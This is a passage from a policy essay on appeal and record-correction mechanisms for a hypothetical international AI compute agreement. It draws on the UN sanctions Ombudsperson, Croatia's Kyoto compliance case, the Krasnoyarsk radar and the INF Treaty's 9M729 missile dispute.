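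By September 2024, 102 cases had gone through the whole process, and 71 of them had ended in removal from the list (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). People with good cases are more likely to apply, so this 70% success rate doesn't mean that 70% of the list was wrong. The Ombudsperson also asks whether there is enough reason to list someone today, rather than whether the committee was right originally, so someone who has left al-Qaida could succeed even if the original entry was accurate.

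The process is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's case reached the committee in June 2023, but the committee didn't remove him from the list until August 2024. Seven states never answered the Ombudsperson's requests in the two cases completed during the six months that Malanjum covers. Malanjum also complained that the office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, and warned that the UN's shortage of cash could prevent in-person interviews. The office is temporary, and its current mandate runs until June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024).

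### Croatia's appeal under Kyoto

The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee was a standing panel that could find a country in non-compliance. Its case against Croatia depended on how Croatia's emission allowance was calculated. Kyoto based most countries' allowances on their emissions in 1990, when Croatia was still part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power plants in the other republics. In 2006 the members of the parent climate convention let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions of 31.7 million. Croatia's Kyoto target was 95% of its 1990 level over five years, so the addition gave it 3.5 million × 0.95 × 5, or about 16.6 million, extra emission units.

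In Croatia's case, expert reviewers questioned whether a decision under the convention also applied to the Kyoto Protocol. The enforcement branch issued a preliminary finding against Croatia on 13 October 2009. It received Croatia's written reply, held a hearing in Bonn and confirmed the finding on 26 November, 44 days after the preliminary finding. The branch suspended Croatia from emissions trading and told it to produce a plan to correct the problem.

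The only ground for appeal was a denial of due process, meaning an unfair procedure. According to UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), appeals went to the assembly of all Kyoto members, which could override the enforcement branch by a three-quarters vote. The case would then return to the branch. The finding stood while the appeal was pending. Croatia invoked due process, but much of its argument was about the law. It said the branch had misread the treaty and that five other countries moving to market economies had received similar concessions without objection.

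Nobody ruled on these arguments. The assembly ran out of time at its 2010 session, and UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) records that Croatia withdrew its appeal before the next session. Croatia then accepted the reviewers' figures, and the secretariat entered them in its database. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012) restored Croatia's trading rights on 8 February 2012, more than 26 months after the finding.

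### Who can appeal, and what happens meanwhile?

| | Ombudsperson | EU courts in Kadi's case | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | A listed person, company or group | A person whose assets the EU has frozen | The country found in non-compliance |
| To whom | The Ombudsperson, who advises the committee | Judges | The assembly of member states |
| Grounds | Not enough reason for the listing today | Breach of rights, or lack of evidence | Denial of due process |
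| If the appeal succeeds | The name normally comes off the list | The EU's freeze ends, but the UN listing remains | The panel must look at the case again |
| Until then | The sanctions stay | The freeze normally stays | The finding stays |

Politicians can overrule the Ombudsperson and the Kyoto panel only with broad agreement. An AI agreement could copy this useful feature by letting a technical panel clear A unless three-quarters of the members objected. That would protect A from a hostile majority, but it would also make the panel's mistakes harder to overturn.

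Kyoto's narrow grounds for appeal would suit an AI agreement less well. Croatia and its reviewers mostly agreed on the numbers and argued about a rule, whereas A and B disagree about what happened. A should be able to appeal when new evidence appears, such as a log it could not release earlier.

Delay would also do more damage. If the penalty for a breach were a ban on buying chips, an innocent state could lose 14 months of purchases if its appeal took as long as Chekkouri's case. Until the appeal is over, the members could impose only penalties they can reverse, such as extra inspections or putting chip deliveries in storage.

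### Two disputes without a neutral judge

#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. Each side could build large radars to warn of an attack, but only along its borders and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

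Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. This explanation resembled A's "maintenance" because outsiders could see the building but not its purpose. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty and that the Americans did not accept Moscow's explanation.

The Soviet Union let American visitors tour the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar site in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* raised the possibility that the tour was a way to admit a mistake without saying so. Moscow also made accusations. A Soviet brief, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, cited a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. At the 1988 treaty review, the Americans said new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets tore down the Krasnoyarsk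 radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported him saying that the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth. That may be true, but Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that dismantling had begun by May 1990.

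The Americans were right that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was illegal, but probably wrong to suspect that it was there to direct a missile defence. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on two former Soviet experts, who wrote that economics decided the choice of site. By their account, the radar was for early warning, but a legal site in the far north had brutal weather and no infrastructure. A good record would therefore have confirmed the breach and corrected the suspicion about the radar's purpose.

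The admission came because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range weapons and the radar was an obstacle. The Americans had also looked for a way to make it easier for the Soviets to back down. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, discussed letting the Soviets salvage part of their investment for other uses while both sides issued a statement about the treaty.

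#### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the American account of how Russia exploited an exception in the treaty, which let a state test missiles meant for ships or aircraft at long range from a fixed launcher on land. According to this account, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each kind of test could look legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

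Russia denied violating the INF Treaty, and did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017. Even then, Russia said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without making progress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) recounts.

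In January 2019 Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military officers, but American and NATO officials stayed away. Their absence was reasonable, because nobody can tell from a canister how far a missile flies. Even a 480-kilometre flight would not show that the missile could fly no farther, while a single 600-kilometre flight from a mobile launcher would have proved the breach. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019 with the two accounts still in conflict.

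Stronger public evidence appeared six years later. A senior Ukrainian official said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and a military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes images of debris marked "9M729" from a village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an independent missile analyst, found the debris consistent with that missile. The debris makes Russia's denial much harder to believe, although Russia could have improved the missile since 2019. Ukraine's claims alone would not be enough, because it is at war with Russia.

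In the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the INF Treaty, the accused state denied the charge for years and made charges of its own. The Soviet Union gave way on Krasnoyarsk because it wanted the next treaty more than the radar. By 2019 the United States was ready to leave the INF Treaty, and Krepon speculates that Russia's generals wanted to be rid of it too.

### Correcting an entry without deleting it

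An append-only log seems to conflict with a right to correction, but the record keeper can correct an entry by adding to it. The original stays, the reply and the ruling follow, and a label shows the current status. If A's maintenance turned out to be genuine, its case might look like this:

| Date | Addition | Status shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | B's evidence and A's one-word reply | Unresolved anomaly |
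| 20 March | A's repair orders and job logs, matching hashes it gave B on 5 March | Contested |
| 10 April | Experts' report on the repeated test | Under review |
| 30 April | Ruling that the work was maintenance but that A failed to announce it | Training claim rejected; reporting breach confirmed |

Existing records already do parts of this. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) marked the committee's August 2026 changes to its terrorist list with strikethrough and underlining, so readers could see the old wording and the new. The Kyoto committee's annual report for 2008 (UNFCCC, 2008) printed a written submission by Canada as well as the decisions about Canada. Croatia's file still contains the finding, the appeal, the withdrawal of the appeal and the restoration of trading rights.

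An entry should also be corrected when a state or person loses an appeal but disproves some of the allegations. For example, an appeal may disprove two of five allegations while the other three still justify the entry. Malanjum has repeatedly asked the sanctions committee to use the Ombudsperson's reports to update its published reasons when a name stays on the list, partly out of fairness to people who apply again.

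The status also has to show why a case ended. In 2025 the Security Council took Syria's transitional president off the terrorist list, as *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* notes, and delegates spoke of removing obstacles to the country's economic recovery. Removing him did not mean the original listing was a mistake. An AI record would need separate labels for "accusation disproved", "breach remedied" and "penalty lifted for political reasons".

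B could circulate the entry of 6 March with a valid inclusion proof and leave out everything that followed. To guard against this, readers would need software that looks up the entry's latest status in a recent version of the log and warns them if it cannot find one.

### Cases that correction does not settle

#### Secret evidence

Suppose B knows about A's training from an agent inside the company. A may identify the agent if B reveals the evidence, but A cannot answer evidence it hasn't seen. Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the missile tests. That may well have been Russia's motive, but an innocent state would have asked for the same information.

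The Ombudsperson offers a partial solution. By September 2024 the office had 22 standing arrangements with governments to see classified information, plus one for a particular case. Under rules adopted that year, the listed person receives the Ombudsperson's report with sensitive passages blacked out. In Chekkouri's case the report arrived two weeks after the decision, so he could not respond to it beforehand.

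An AI agreement could let a neutral examiner see the accusing state's secret evidence, but the examiner might be unable to question the accused state about it without revealing the source. A safer rule would let secret evidence trigger a query or an inspection but not support a finding on its own. Some real breaches would then go unconfirmed, but that seems better than finding a state in breach on evidence it cannot challenge.

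#### Accusations in bad faith

B might accuse A repeatedly just to see its logs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council can consider making a state pay for an inspection that it requested abusively. The cost would hardly deter a great power that wanted to inspect a rival's best data centre. An annual limit on challenges, like New START's limit of 18 inspections, would deter it more, because each false accusation would use up a chance to investigate a real violation.

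The record could also show how many of each state's accusations had succeeded. But B may have made a rejected accusation in good faith, based on faulty sensor readings. States that feared a bad score might also stop reporting their suspicions. Countercharges need their own entries, so that A cannot draw attention away from a question about its chips by raising five about B's.

#### Trade secrets entered by mistake

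If a state's engineers accidentally attach training code to a reply, the state will want it deleted. The record keeper can mostly avoid this problem by storing files separately and putting only hash commitments in the permanent log. It could then delete the file and the random number used in the commitment, and add a note of who ordered the deletion and when. The remaining hash would reveal practically nothing about the file, and the state could still prove what the file had contained by using its own copies of both.

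Even if the code had gone into the log itself, the operator could erase the text and keep its hash, and the proofs for all other entries would still work. But no procedure can make B forget what it has already copied. On a distributed ledger, every holder would have to delete its copy, and A could not check that they had. A short delay before other states can open new files would give A a chance to catch the mistake.

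#### People and companies

The job on A's 2,000 chips may have run under the account of a cloud customer. A would have an interest in blaming that customer, and B might not care who at A's site was responsible. The customer could lose its business because of the entry, even though it is not a party to the agreement. Under Kyoto's rules, only the country concerned could appeal.

The Ombudsperson shows that an international body can hear individuals directly. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners* says that people and organisations on the terrorist list can apply without a lawyer, and Malanjum stresses that they, not their governments, must apply. Individuals acting alone brought 102 of the first 111 cases. The office doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants.

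Most UN sanctions lists give people less recourse. Requests for removal go to an official called the Focal Point, whose role the Security Council strengthened in July 2024, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024). In May 2025 the Secretary-General had still not appointed anyone to run the new procedure.

An AI agreement could avoid many such cases by leaving names out. A description such as "a customer of the site" is usually enough to decide whether A kept its promise. If the members need to name a company or an engineer, that company or engineer should receive the allegation, be able to add a reply without A's permission, and have a right to ask the technical panel for a correction.
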